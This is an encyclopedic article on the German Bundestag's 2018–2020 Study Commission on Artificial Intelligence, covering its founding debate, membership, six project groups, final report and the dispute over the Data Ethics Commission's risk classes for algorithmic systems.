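# The German Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

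## Founding, mandate and members, 2018

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of Germany's federal parliament. Its 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts met from September 2018 to October 2020 to study artificial intelligence (AI) and draft recommendations for lawmakers. Their final report, about 800 pages long, covers six fields of use, including industry, health care and public administration, and issues that arise in all six, such as discrimination and risk.

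In 2018, "AI" mostly meant machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person. Spam filters, search engines and translation programs already used it.

Six parliamentary groups sat in the Bundestag during the 2017–2021 term. A group (Fraktion) is made up of members of one party or, in the case of the CDU and CSU, two allied parties. The conservative CDU/CSU and the social democratic SPD governed in coalition. The right-wing AfD, the liberal FDP, Die Linke (the Left) and Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (the Greens) were in opposition.

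### What a study commission can do

The German name, Enquete-Kommission, comes from the French word for an inquiry (Bundestag leaflet, 2018). Such commissions date from 1969. They are meant to prepare decisions on broad and difficult subjects together with people from outside parliament (*Enquete-Kommissionen*, Bundestag data handbook, 2014).

Paragraph 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure governs study commissions. The Bundestag may set one up, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it, so a large enough opposition can force an inquiry on an unwilling majority. The parliamentary groups try to agree on the members, whom the president of the Bundestag then appoints. If they cannot agree, each group names members in proportion to its strength. The rules recommend no more than nine members from outside the groups, but the AI commission had 19 outside experts.

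A study commission's one firm duty is to deliver its report early enough for the Bundestag to debate it before the term ends. It cannot make law, and the government does not have to follow its advice. When the Greens asked in April 2020 what ministers had done with the commission's first provisional recommendations, the federal government replied in *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) that it did not act on interim reports and would not comment on them publicly.

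### The internet commission of 2010–2013

The AI commission's direct forerunner was a study commission on the internet and digital society, which ran from 2010 to 2013. Its 17 members of parliament and 17 experts examined how digital networks were changing public life. The commission treated the public as an eighteenth expert and let anyone comment and propose text through a participation website. The final report included a section in which the experts looked back, under headings that described the commission's purpose modestly. Wolfgang Schulz wrote about knowledge for parliament to decide with, Christof Weinhardt wrote about ideas for parliament, and Jeanette Hofmann called the commission a node in a network.

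In the Bundestag's debate of June 2018, Mario Mieruch, a member without a group, said that experts from the internet commission still complained that almost none of its proposals had led to political decisions (Bundestag 2018). The Greens wrote in their 2020 question that, to their knowledge, the government had never taken up the recommendations. Both were critics of the government, and neither went through the proposals one by one. Still, none of the three coalition speakers who followed Mieruch disputed this claim.

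The participation website stayed in use after the commission that had started it ended. In the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), the programme of an online event, the AI commission invited viewers to send questions through the same address. But the Bundestag did not write public participation into the AI commission's mandate, which Anna Christmann of the Greens called a missed opportunity.

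### The founding motion

On 7 and 8 May 2018 the leaderships of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD groups agreed to propose a commission on AI before the summer recess. Their draft, the CSU-Landesgruppe's *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2018), contains eleven questions. (The Landesgruppe is the CSU's contingent within the joint group.) Several are about industrial policy, such as what conditions Germany and the EU needed to lead in innovation, where research fell short, and how results could reach small and medium-sized firms faster. Others are about how AI would change work and collective bargaining, how to reconcile data protection with technical progress, and whether using AI in some areas of life would be ethically indefensible, or ethically required.

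The draft leans towards optimism about AI. Its first question is how to hold a "balanced" debate that "in particular" emphasises the opportunities, and its question on ethical principles includes how ethics might create more economic value.

By the time the motion reached the floor as paper 19/2978, dated 26 June, the FDP and Die Linke had joined as sponsors. Its title had expanded from AI's "social responsibility and economic potential" in May to social responsibility and "economic, social and ecological potential". Christmann attributed the wider mandate to talks across the groups, and Dieter Janecek, also of the Greens, thanked the coalition for taking up green ideas. Petra Sitte of Die Linke welcomed a question in the motion that the May draft had not raised in that form, about how people should deal with machines that suddenly have properties comparable to human ones.

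The core of the commission's task kept the coalition's original wording. The commission was to develop "concrete proposals" for political decision-makers and, based on its findings, identify where the state needed to act in Germany, in Europe and internationally. The final report was due after the summer recess of 2020, which left about a year before the next election to turn its advice into law.

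### The debate of 28 June 2018

All six groups supported the motion, so the hour of debate was mostly about the commission's purpose. Sören Bartol, who opened for the SPD, first addressed why a commission was needed when France already had an AI centre and the German government would present the outline of its own AI strategy within three weeks. He answered that a technology this disruptive called for a debate across the whole of society.

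Several speakers thought Germany was late. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP listed eight countries that already had national strategies, from Canada to China, and would have liked more groundwork before the commission started. Sitte remarked that the term artificial intelligence was 60 years old. Martin Hebner of the AfD interrupted Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU to ask what there was left to define, since companies were already using the technology. Schön replied that politics sets the conditions under which companies use it. Tankred Schipanski, also of the CDU/CSU, thought the timing was right because the applications were still at an early stage. Christmann worried that ministers might use the commission to hide a lack of progress on promised projects. She had seen neither a concept nor a budget for the planned Franco-German AI centre.

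The FDP was the most reluctant to regulate. Brandenburg asked for "regulatory sandboxes", controlled test environments with light rules, and argued that if lawmakers had stepped in after Carl Benz's first accident, people might still be riding to hospital on horseback. Yet he also wanted parliament to set ethical limits before the large technology companies wrote their own. The CDU/CSU speakers stressed both human dignity and German engineering. Schipanski wanted ethical boundaries for the partnership between humans and machines, and Andreas Steier, an engineer, thought Germany could compete on quality and safety against American consumer data and Chinese data practices.

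Speakers on the left focused on who would profit. Bartol wanted the wealth that machines produce to reach everyone. His SPD colleague René Röspel wondered whether a social market economy could manage that or whether society would need a different social contract. Jessica Tatti of Die Linke asked the commission to question "neoliberal" habits of thought, and pointed out that whole regions still lacked the broadband that self-driving cars would need.

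AfD members differed in their views of the commission. Uwe Kamann welcomed it, warned of Chinese-style social scoring and called for an economic programme to catch up with the United States and China. Marc Jongen focused on manipulation and citizens' autonomy. Hebner heckled that the exercise was occupational therapy. Jongen also complained that nobody had asked the AfD to co-sponsor the motion, and Schipanski answered that the sponsors had asked every group.

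Daniela Kolbe gave the most concrete speech, for the SPD. She said the commission would have to decide how much autonomy to allow in weapons, whether people in need of care have a right to human touch, and whether judges should rely on software that predicts reoffending. She cited the use of such software in Pennsylvania, where she said skin colour weighed heavily in the result.

Speakers said little about the fear that AI might one day escape human control. Schön and Janecek both mentioned the Terminator, and Janecek said that present systems were nowhere near it. Röspel cited Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could be the worst thing to happen to humanity, and Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU added that Hawking had said "the best or the worst". Sitte, however, wanted the commission to settle who would end up dominating whom.

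### The dispute over closed meetings

The sharpest disagreement was over whether the commission should meet in public. Its meetings were to be closed as a rule, and the Greens moved an amendment (paper 19/3016) to open all of them. Christmann argued that people accept a new technology only if they trust it, and that trust requires open debate. Janecek pointed to France, where the government had held more than 200 local events on AI.

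Die Linke voted for the Greens' amendment, although it had co-sponsored the motion the Greens wanted to change. The AfD and one member of the FDP also voted for it. According to *Wenn Maschinen denken*, a report in the Bundestag's weekly *Das Parlament*, the CDU/CSU and SPD voted it down. No speaker from either group gave a reason for keeping the meetings closed. Kolbe came closest, without mentioning the amendment, when she praised study commissions as places where groups work towards consensus, something she often missed in current politics. The two groups may have wanted closed meetings because it is easier to compromise without an audience.

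The commission met in private by default but could open its sessions to the public. The Bundestag's agenda *Die 11. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) describes the June 2019 session as partly public. In the Bundestag's *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, the commission later recalled a cross-party consensus that the public should be involved. The parliamentary groups did share that aim, but they had disagreed on the first day about how to achieve it.

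### A second commission for vocational training

The Bundestag founded another study commission on 28 June, on vocational training in the digital world of work. *Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt* (Lauterbach and Fahimi, 2018) names the same four sponsors. The AI commission was to study the technology itself and the technical, legal, political and ethical questions it raises, while the training commission was to find out where and how training had to change. The latter's founding motion, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), lists curricula, the equipment of vocational schools, the training of teachers and the willingness of small firms to take apprentices. The training commission had until the end of the term to report.

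The two commissions' subjects overlapped. The vocational commission also had to study how digitalisation changes occupations and businesses, while the coalition's May draft for the AI commission had included AI's effects on work. The AI commission later assigned work, education and research to one of its six project groups.

### Members

The motion for the vocational commission gave seven of the 19 parliamentary seats to the CDU/CSU, four to the SPD and two to each of the other four groups. If the groups could not agree on the experts, they were to name them in the same proportions. The AI commission also had 19 parliamentarians and 19 experts, and its experts were divided in those proportions. The groups regarded the experts as their own choices. In a statement of 11 September 2018, the SPD's parliamentary group referred to the experts "appointed by us" (SPD-Fraktion, 2018). The names below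 come from the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) and are as of June 2020.

| Group | Number of experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 7 | Susanne Dehmel, Wolfgang Ecker, Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer, Antonio Krüger, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, Sebastian Wieczorek |
| SPD | 4 | Sami Haddadin, Jan Kuhlen, Lena-Sophie Müller, Lothar Schröder |
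| AfD | 2 | Boris Hollas, Knut Löschke |
| FDP | 2 | Aljoscha Burchardt, Andrea Martin |
| Die Linke | 2 | Florian Butollo, Katharina Zweig |
| Greens | 2 | Hannah Bast, Stefan Heumann |

The two governing groups had chosen 11 of the 19 experts. The experts were full members and did not have to follow the group that chose them, but a recommendation that the coalition's members and nominees all disliked had little chance of a majority.

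Schön had promised scientists, theologians, entrepreneurs, employers and unions. Researchers ended up best represented. Nine of the 19 held the title of professor, including Zweig, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, and Haddadin, acting director of the Munich School of Robotics and Machine Intelligence (MIRMI, *The AI-Study Commission published its final report*). Business was also well represented, mostly through the CDU/CSU and the FDP. Wieczorek came from the software company SAP, Martin from IBM and Dehmel from Bitkom, the association of the digital industry. Schröder, an SPD choice, was a trade unionist who later compiled a reader of the commission's findings with Röspel (Schröder and Röspel 2020). Organised civil society was less well represented, with Heumann from a technology policy think tank and Müller from Initiative D21, a network concerned with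 digital society.

The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with Bundestag president Wolfgang Schäuble attending (Röspel, 2018, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*). The commission on vocational training also held its first meeting that day (Vaatz and Staffler, 2018, *Die berufliche Bildung muss modernisiert und an die Anforderungen der digitalen Arbeitswelt*). Kolbe became chair of the AI commission. She had told the Bundestag in June that she liked study commissions and that AI would shape the life of her daughter, then not quite three, for better or worse.

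## Two years of work: meetings, public participation and six project groups

The commission did most of its drafting in six project groups. Schröder and Röspel count 94 meetings of the full commission and the groups, almost one a week for two years. The groups for business, work and mobility each had 13 full members: five from the CDU/CSU's side, three from the SPD's, two from the AfD's and one from each of the other three parties. Together the coalition partners had a majority, but the CDU/CSU could lose a vote if the SPD sided with the opposition.

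The project groups on business, government and health worked from February to September 2019. Those on work, mobility and the media followed from October 2019 to the summer of 2020. Meanwhile, the full commission dealt with subjects that concerned all six groups, such as data and law. Outside specialists spoke to both the project groups and the full commission, and the Bundestag published online the presentations they gave to the full commission. Some sessions, such as the one on ethics on 3 June 2019, were partly public.

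The first three groups published summaries of their findings on 18 December 2019, and the other three in September 2020. The summaries give the majority's position. Members could add dissenting opinions only to the final report, so until then readers could see disagreements only where a group had mentioned them, sometimes in a footnote. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (Röspel 2020), the SPD's spokesman recalled that the 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes argued.

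### Public participation and the pandemic

The Bundestag hired the nexus Institut to find out what interested citizens thought of the commission's results. According to the institute's *Online participation and focus groups on the results of the enquete commission*, the plan for November 2019 to June 2020 combined an online platform, focus groups and a symposium where participants would meet the commission.

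The platform opened in spring 2020. Liquid Democracy, which developed the software, explains in *Enquete Commission AI* that people could answer the commission's questions and comment on each other's answers. Their comments were meant to inform an expert opinion for the commission and, through it, the recommendations. In the English summary of the final report, which the Bundestag (2020) published in October, the commission thanked citizens for their contributions but did not say how many people took part or name any recommendation that their comments had changed.

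The internet commission had let the public propose changes to its project groups' texts before adopting them. Liquid Democracy's *Enquetebeteiligung Deutscher Bundestag* reports 3,250 participants and more than 80,000 ratings, proposals and comments. When the AI commission opened its platform, three of its six project groups had already finished meeting, so citizens had less opportunity to influence the text.

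Because of the pandemic, the commission then cancelled the focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland, and moved its meetings wholly or partly online. It also added a chapter on AI and the coronavirus to the report. It presented its findings in a livestream on 28 September 2020, with half an hour scheduled for all six parliamentary groups to sum up. The finished report came out a month later.

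### Comparable inquiries abroad

The UK House of Lords, the French government and the European Parliament ran similar inquiries. The Lords committee on AI had 13 members, worked for about ten months and reported in April 2018. In France, the prime minister asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to lead an inquiry with a small team. Villani delivered a proposed national strategy in March 2018, after about six months. The European Parliament's special committee on AI in a digital age (AIDA) had 33 members and sat from September 2020 to spring 2022. Parliament adopted the committee's report in May 2022.

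The Lords committee and AIDA heard outside experts as witnesses, while the Bundestag gave them half the seats on its commission. The Lords committee asked the British government to align its definition of autonomous weapons with those of other countries, whereas the German commission wanted a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Business

Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU chaired the business group. In the summary that the Bundestag published in December 2019, its members acknowledged that they had started with very different views. Some connected AI with productivity, growth and a better life, while others feared that it would worsen problems that digitalisation was already causing in the labour market and for social justice. They also disagreed about whether AI systems are neutral, an "empty shell" without values of their own. Both sides could cite studies, but no generally accepted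 data could settle the question.

The group began with a stocktake and a shared goal for 2030, and used scenarios to examine the options open to start-ups, smaller firms and corporations. Its guiding aims were that AI should improve people's lives, strengthen social cohesion and help people take part in society.

The group found that Germany had excellent basic research but struggled to turn it into products. Companies of all sizes were investing in AI, but the technology had not yet spread through the economy. Internationally, large data companies and start-ups were leading.

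- For start-ups, the group proposed regional clusters, less bureaucracy, public contracts that reward innovation, and venture capital through funds that invest in other funds.
- Smaller established firms were to get advice from competence centres and AI trainers, and to pool their data, for instance in cooperatives. In its final summary, the commission presented such pools as a way to offset the advantage that Google, Amazon and other large platforms draw from their own data.
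- For corporations, the summary has no comparable programme. The proposals that affect them most are in competition law, with rules of conduct for dominant platforms and more legal certainty for companies that want to cooperate on data.

The majority wanted the state to spend more on AI and to target the money better. The government planned to spend €3 billion by 2025, more than France or Britain planned, but the Chinese city of Tianjin alone had announced €12.8 billion. A minority, whom the summary does not name, objected that the state should fund only AI that serves the common good, not AI as such. This dispute is closely related to the one about neutrality. If AI is neutral, the state can fund it broadly and deal with harmful uses separately, but if design choices already favour some interests over others, the choice of what to fund matters from the start.

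The proposal for "moonshots", ambitious projects with a benefit to society, partly reflected the minority's position. The commission later argued that such projects need public support because competition does not yet reward some useful applications. The business group had hoped to collect ideas for moonshots from the public, but the final summary does not name any projects.

To move research into practice faster, the group proposed test spaces like the "sandboxes" that Mario Brandenburg, one of its deputy members, had asked for in the founding debate. A hospital or a stretch of motorway could serve as one. The group also wanted a standard nationwide contract, so that universities and companies would not have to negotiate patent rights each time.

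Most of the proposals on data sharing relied on incentives and on common standards for linking separate data sets. The group also discussed two stronger measures: setting up data trustees, and requiring companies to share data if they win public contracts and either provide essential public services or have privileged access to data. The group was divided over privacy law. The majority listed obstacles to collecting and processing personal data among the reasons Europe might struggle to compete, but according to a footnote, the SPD and the Greens did not regard data protection as an obstacle.

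The group proposed central monitoring because a lack of reliable data had hampered its own discussions. It wanted data on the economic effects of AI, separated as far as possible from the effects of digitalisation in general, and measurable indicators for each goal of the national AI strategy. A central body would steer AI policy and have the power to issue instructions. This may have been the group's most demanding proposal, since the body would have had authority over work that several ministries shared.

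### Work, education and research

Few companies were using AI when the work group, chaired by René Röspel of the SPD, finished its report. According to figures the Bundestag published with the group's summary, 6 percent of firms in Germany used AI in 2020, and another 22 percent were testing it or planning to. The group concluded that there was too little experience to give general advice on how companies should use AI.

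The group was also cautious about predicting job losses. Earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed, but the group doubted that this would necessarily happen again. AI might change cognitive work, which machines had largely not affected. The group thought that mass redundancies in some occupations could coincide with a shortage of skilled workers in others.

Its strongest proposals concerned co-determination, the legal right of German employees to a say in how their company is run, usually through an elected works council. The group argued that a single consultation at the start is not enough, because a learning system keeps changing after a company installs it. It proposed that employees' representatives help set the system's goals and configuration, and later help evaluate and develop it. They should also have a say over the resulting workload, a right to propose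 training, and access to outside experts paid for by the employer or the state.

The group insisted that people continue to make personnel decisions. It also said employers should not feed personnel software data that employees cannot consciously control. This seems to rule out judging applicants by involuntary signals such as facial movements, though the summary gives no examples. Anyone affected should learn in advance which data a system uses, for what purpose and by what logic.

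In education, the group wanted computer science to be compulsory in schools and proposed a public learning platform for adults. It ran out of time on the future of social security and asked for another body to take this up. In response, the Study Commission recommended an expert commission on the subject in the next parliamentary term.

The final summary combines business and work in one chapter. In it, the commission calls for updating co-determination while developing the existing balance between employees' rights and property rights. This demand is vaguer than the work group's list of powers. Petra Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo signed Die Linke's dissenting opinion on the chapter. Tatti had been the party's only full member in both the business and work groups, with Butollo as deputy.

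### Government

The government group split into three working groups, on public administration, on smart cities and open data, and on security. For public administration, the commission recommended regular checks for discrimination wherever equal treatment is especially important, such as access to social benefits. Reviewers would examine both the machine's result and the official's final decision.

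Checking both makes sense because the group did not know how often officials overrule a software recommendation, and it asked for studies on this. If they nearly always accept the recommendation, having a person sign off on the decision offers little protection.

The commission called on the government to keep working towards a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems, and to do so in a way that allows as many states as possible to take part. That condition leaves some room for compromise, since fewer states might sign a stricter text.

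### Health

The health group's main concern was access to data. In a summary that the Bundestag published in December 2019, the group proposed letting patients voluntarily release their data for research, choose how much to release, and withdraw consent later. Separate trust centres would anonymise the data or replace names with codes before the data entered a national register or a network of registers. Researchers could then compare a cancer patient, for instance, with many similar cases to find the best therapy.

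Hospitals would first need better information technology. The association of German university hospitals estimated that each of its clinics was underinvesting in IT by €5 million to €10 million a year. The group wanted to raise the rate of investment in health IT to the international level of 4 percent, with federal and state governments sharing the effort. It also asked the federal government to draw up an AI strategy for health care within a year, with funding for the following five years.

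In nursing, the group wanted AI to give staff more time for patients. It wanted decisions about whether a machine takes over a task to be based on the quality of care, not cost pressure.

### Mobility

The mobility group, chaired by Daniela Kluckert of the FDP, made one of the most direct recommendations. According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the state should use its ownership of Deutsche Bahn to oblige the company to adopt available AI as quickly as possible and to set milestones for later uses. The group hoped this would make an overloaded rail network safer and more reliable.

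It also recommended certifying AI systems under the existing standards for other technology at first, to avoid slowing development, and adding new ones later if necessary. It called for a research programme on how to verify AI systems, a field it described as almost untouched. These recommendations are in tension, because regulators would be approving AI systems under standards written for other technology while researchers were still working out how to test such systems.

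The group warned that the pandemic had disrupted air, road and rail travel so much that some of the forecast figures in its report were no longer valid. The group stood by its recommendations but suggested that later studies determine which were most urgent.

### The media

The media group spent much of its time on upload filters, programs that check content before it appears on a platform. A 2019 EU directive obliges platforms to act against uploads of copyrighted works for which they have no permission. The group explained in its summary, which the Bundestag published in September 2020, that software can match a film clip or a song to the original quite reliably, even if someone has mirrored it or added noise. However, it cannot reliably determine whether the use is illegal, because that may depend on a licence or on context. Filters for hate speech have similar trouble with irony, parody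 and quotation.

The group therefore advised strongly against routine filtering without human control. In the final report, the commission accepted filters that sort material for a person to review. It wanted to limit automatic deletion to content that must not spread in any context.

Political microtargeting means using personal data to show different advertisements to particular groups of voters. Some platforms had restricted the practice voluntarily, but the commission recommended replacing these promises with a legal limit on the behavioural data used for it. The limit would cover both the advertiser's choice of audience and the platform's software, which decides who sees the advertisement. The group also called for consistent labels on texts written by AI and an independent body to help newsrooms, police and others detect deepfakes, which are recordings that falsely show real people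 saying or doing something.

The CDU/CSU dissented from the media group's recommendations on media markets and from the final summary's chapter on people and society, which covers the media. It probably objected to a digital tax on platforms. In September the group had said it would be sensible to adapt competition law and "possibly" introduce such a tax. By October the commission was calling the tax a useful way to preserve media diversity, because platforms' AI-based services win them a disproportionate share of advertising. Eight CDU/CSU members of parliament and four experts signed the dissent. Three of the seven experts the CDU/CSU had chosen, Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, did not sign it.

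## The final report of October 2020: definition, risk and regulation

The Bundestag published the final report on 28 October 2020 as paper 19/23700. Part A is a summary, and part B describes the commission's mandate and working methods. Part C contains the analysis and recommendations, first in a general report (Mantelbericht) on questions common to all six fields of use, then in the reports of the project groups.

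The general report takes up only about 70 of the roughly 800 pages. Its ten chapters cover the term AI, data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability, research and the coronavirus.

Schröder and Röspel count 71 dissenting opinions (Sondervoten) and six replies to them, or about one dissent for every 11 pages. Members could use a dissent to reject a passage without rejecting the whole report. Nearly all the parliamentary groups approved the report, and Jungle World reported that only Die Linke abstained. Petra Sitte objected that the report defined Europe's path merely as competition with the United States and China, and that it lacked proposals for basing AI on a different, European idea of social and democratic values.

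### What the commission meant by AI

The commission deliberately did not define AI. According to the Bundestag's English summary, the term was repeatedly criticised as awkward and emotionally charged because it can trigger exaggerated expectations and fears. The members instead agreed to describe AI systems as intelligent systems, made of hardware, software or both, that people design to solve complex problems in the digital or physical world. These systems collect and analyse data and respond with suitable behaviour.

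This description would not help anyone decide whether a particular program is AI, because it already contains the word "intelligent". That matters little in a report, but a company needs to know whether a law applies to its product. The commission avoided this problem by narrowing its subject to learning systems, which is what "AI system" means in the rest of the report.

The Data Ethics Commission (2019), by contrast, wrote recommendations for all algorithmic systems. The federal government had appointed this separate expert body in July 2018 to advise it on data, algorithms and AI. It regarded AI as just one kind of algorithmic system and covered all kinds because they raise similar ethical and legal questions. For example, a program that follows hand-written rules can also wrongly refuse someone a benefit.

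The Study Commission also limited itself to weak AI, which performs specific tasks, whereas strong AI would reproduce or simulate human intelligence in full. The distinction dates from the 1980s (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025). The commission explained on page 50 that no existing system came near human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how near AI could ever come, and that strong AI was very unlikely in the short or medium term. It therefore focused on systems that were already in use or seemed realistic within a few years.

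The founding motion of 2018 raised the question of how people should deal with machines that suddenly have human-like properties. The commission answered, in effect, that this would not come up soon, a judgement that later looked mistaken. Even in 2020, it justified giving the subject less space, but not dropping it. If scientists disagreed about how far AI could go, the commission could have asked someone to monitor progress, but the summary contains no such request. Its list of long-term research topics ranges from energy supply to hate speech but does not include how to control more capable systems.

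In the ethics chapter, the commission warned readers not to expect human learning or judgement from weak AI just because people use those words for it. It also wrote that only a human can bear responsibility, even though machines can do more and more.

### Data and the CDU/CSU's dissent

The commission wanted more data to be available for AI. Research projects often lacked the resources to share their data, and companies avoided pooling theirs because doing so might break competition law.

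The commission recommended promoting voluntary data sharing, working on access rights, and setting up trusted structures for exchanging non-personal data. It also wanted Europe to depend less on providers outside the EU. It supported GAIA-X, a European data infrastructure project that the German government had started, and suggested that public authorities use their purchasing power to help European suppliers.

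The commission wanted to preserve the balance between data protection and innovation in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It proposed that industry codes of conduct and certification clarify how the GDPR applied to AI where this was unclear. After an evaluation five years later, lawmakers could replace the voluntary commitments with legal rules if necessary.

The commission also suggested examining whether deliberately re-identifying people from anonymised data should be a crime. The Data Ethics Commission had already called for criminalising it, according to *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here’s What the Future May Hold* (Meyer, 2019).

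The CDU/CSU dissented from the summary's chapter on data and from the general report's legal recommendations. Eight of its members of parliament signed the dissent, as did six of the seven experts it had chosen (all but Tina Klüwer). The CDU/CSU probably objected to the privacy proposals, since only those appear in both places. Data protection had already divided the business group. The CDU/CSU may have wanted looser rules than the GDPR's, or it may have opposed replacing voluntary codes with legal rules after five years.

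### Discrimination, ethics and transparency

Researchers had done a lot of work on detecting and preventing discrimination by AI systems. The commission thought the next step was to get their findings into everyday software development, with researchers overseeing the process.

The Data Ethics Commission also proposed considering whether anti-discrimination legislation should cover more cases of automated decision-making. It wanted lawmakers to protect people whom a system treats worse because of a group characteristic that the law does not yet cover. The Study Commission's summary has no comparable proposal. This omission is significant because a learning system can sort people by any pattern in its data, including patterns that no lawmaker has thought of.

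For its chapter on ethics, the commission drew on an analysis of 84 documents on AI ethics. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and solidarity in only six. The commission adopted this general framework and chose eight principles to explain, which included autonomy, transparency and freedom from discrimination but not avoiding harm.

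The chapter is also relevant to the business group's dispute over whether AI is neutral. On page 80, the commission wrote that developers' values are always built into technology. In the summary, it called AI systems a powerful tool, "but ultimately just a tool". Both statements can be true, since a tool may have values built into it, but the second makes AI sound more neutral.

Most of the commission's ideas for putting ethics into practice relied on persuasion. It proposed a professional ethic for software developers and a set of standards, modelled on the German corporate governance code, that companies and authorities could measure themselves against. But it wanted to require transparency about existing ethical principles and how organisations apply them.

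The commission wanted simple labels on systems such as chatbots. It also wanted anyone affected by an AI-based decision to receive enough information to exercise their rights and, if necessary, challenge the decision. This is difficult if nobody can explain how a system reached its result. The business group wrote that this could be a reason not to use a system at all, or to use it only to support a person. It recommended more research on explainable AI and checking whether more transparent methods could do the same job. One option was hybrid systems that learn decision trees, which set out a decision as a series of simple tests.

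### Automated decisions by public authorities

On pages 76 and 77, which Schröder and Röspel reprint in part, the commission considered when a public authority may leave a decision entirely to an AI system, a case where opacity has legal consequences. German law has three provisions on fully automated decisions, one each for taxes, social security and general administration. The commission's answer depends on whether the law gives the official any choice.

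Some laws leave no discretion. They prescribe a fixed result whenever certain conditions apply, typically with words such as "must". For example, if a law requires an office to pay a set allowance to every parent of a child under three, only one decision is lawful once the office has established the facts. A machine may take such a decision if a law explicitly provides for it. A court can compare the result with the law even if it does not know how the machine reached it.

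Other laws leave room for discretion. For example, an office might be free to waive a debt in cases of hardship. Here the commission argued against using opaque systems:

1. The German constitution guarantees that people can have a court review any measure the state takes against them.
2. To review a discretionary decision, the court has to know the main considerations behind it. A bare refusal to waive the debt does not show whether the office considered the person's circumstances properly.
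3. Neural networks and other learning systems do not reveal these considerations. Older expert systems, which apply fixed rules, do.

An authority therefore cannot use a learning system for discretionary decisions while the system remains a black box to outsiders. Even if the system made better decisions than officials do, the court would still lack the reasons for them. However, the commission wrote that learning systems did not meet the requirement "so far", so a system that did reveal its considerations could qualify.

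The law did not yet cover software that only advises an official. It would need to if the software itself placed a burden on the person concerned, which the commission thought possible when a recommendation limits the official's freedom to decide. The more often officials follow such recommendations, the stronger the case for a law. The government group's requested studies of how officials behave would therefore help determine whether parliament had to act.

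### The Data Ethics Commission's risk classes

The most important dispute about regulation was over a proposal by the Data Ethics Commission, a separate body, to sort all algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm. The Data Ethics Commission made the proposal in its October 2019 report, which had 240 pages and 75 recommendations, according to Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019).

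| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Duties such as labelling, a published risk assessment and checks after the system is in use |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Additional measures such as approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Additional measures such as constant supervision through a live link to the system, and publication of the factors in its calculations and their weights |
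| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

Assessors would choose the level based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how many people the system affects and its effect on society as a whole. Likelihood depends partly on how large a role the software plays in the decision and whether anyone can reverse the effects. The assessment covers the people and the setting as well as the program, so the same software could belong to different levels in different places. Meyer's examples are software that shows people different prices based on their profiles, which might need a licence, and killer robots, which would fall under the ban.

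The Data Ethics Commission wanted to put these rules into a new EU regulation that would apply to every sector. More specific European and national laws would then add detail.

Katharina Zweig, one of the two experts Die Linke chose for the Study Commission, had worked on a similar scheme. In a 2019 proposal, she and Tobias Krafft placed systems in a matrix according to how much harm a wrong decision could do and how much people depend on that decision. For example, if only one company among many uses a particular program to rank job applicants, a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. But if all the large employers in a region use the same program, the applicant may meet the same error everywhere, so the software needs stricter control. The Data Ethics Commission likewise treated an operator's market power as relevant to the risk. Zweig did not sign Die Linke's dissent on business and work.

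### Arguments for and against sorting in advance

Industry strongly opposed the five levels. The digital industry association Bitkom complained in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that the scheme assigned a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. It argued that algorithms are not dangerous in themselves, and that general regulation on this basis would create useless bureaucracy and could undermine the government's AI strategy. Bitkom's Susanne Dehmel sat on the Study Commission.

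The drinks machine is a weak example because it would almost certainly belong to Level 1 and face no special measures. But a company would still have to work out which level applied to each of its products, which takes time even for those that need no special measures. Meyer reported a related concern from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that generally favoured tighter rules, that with thousands of systems in existence, some might fall between categories.

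Marit Hansen, a member of the Data Ethics Commission and the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, argued that regulation also helps companies, because they then know what guarantees to demand from their suppliers. Sorting systems in advance also matters because some harm is hard to undo. Regulators who wait for complaints can act only after a system has hurt someone, and people may not know that software was involved in a decision about them.

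The Study Commission did not resolve this dispute. The Bundestag's summary describes sorting AI systems generally and in advance as "controversial" among the members, but does not give their arguments. On page 64 of the full report, the commission warned against placing AI under general suspicion and recommended limiting requirements to high-risk uses. It said the transparency required of a system should depend on how critical the system is in the particular case. It also wanted Germany to press for a uniform EU strategy with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments.

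This compromise mainly affected systems with a moderate potential for harm. The Data Ethics Commission's scheme would have required their operators to label them and publish a risk assessment, duties they would mostly have avoided under the Study Commission's scheme. According to a government reply published by the German Bundestag (2022), the European Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk under the EU's proposed AI Act. If the Study Commission had set a similar threshold, its requirements would have left out at least 85 percent of systems.

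The commission avoided a single detailed risk scale for the whole economy. It wanted to review the existing rules for each sector and add requirements where AI created additional risks. Under this approach, somebody still has to decide which uses are high-risk, and companies need to know the answer before they put a product on the market.

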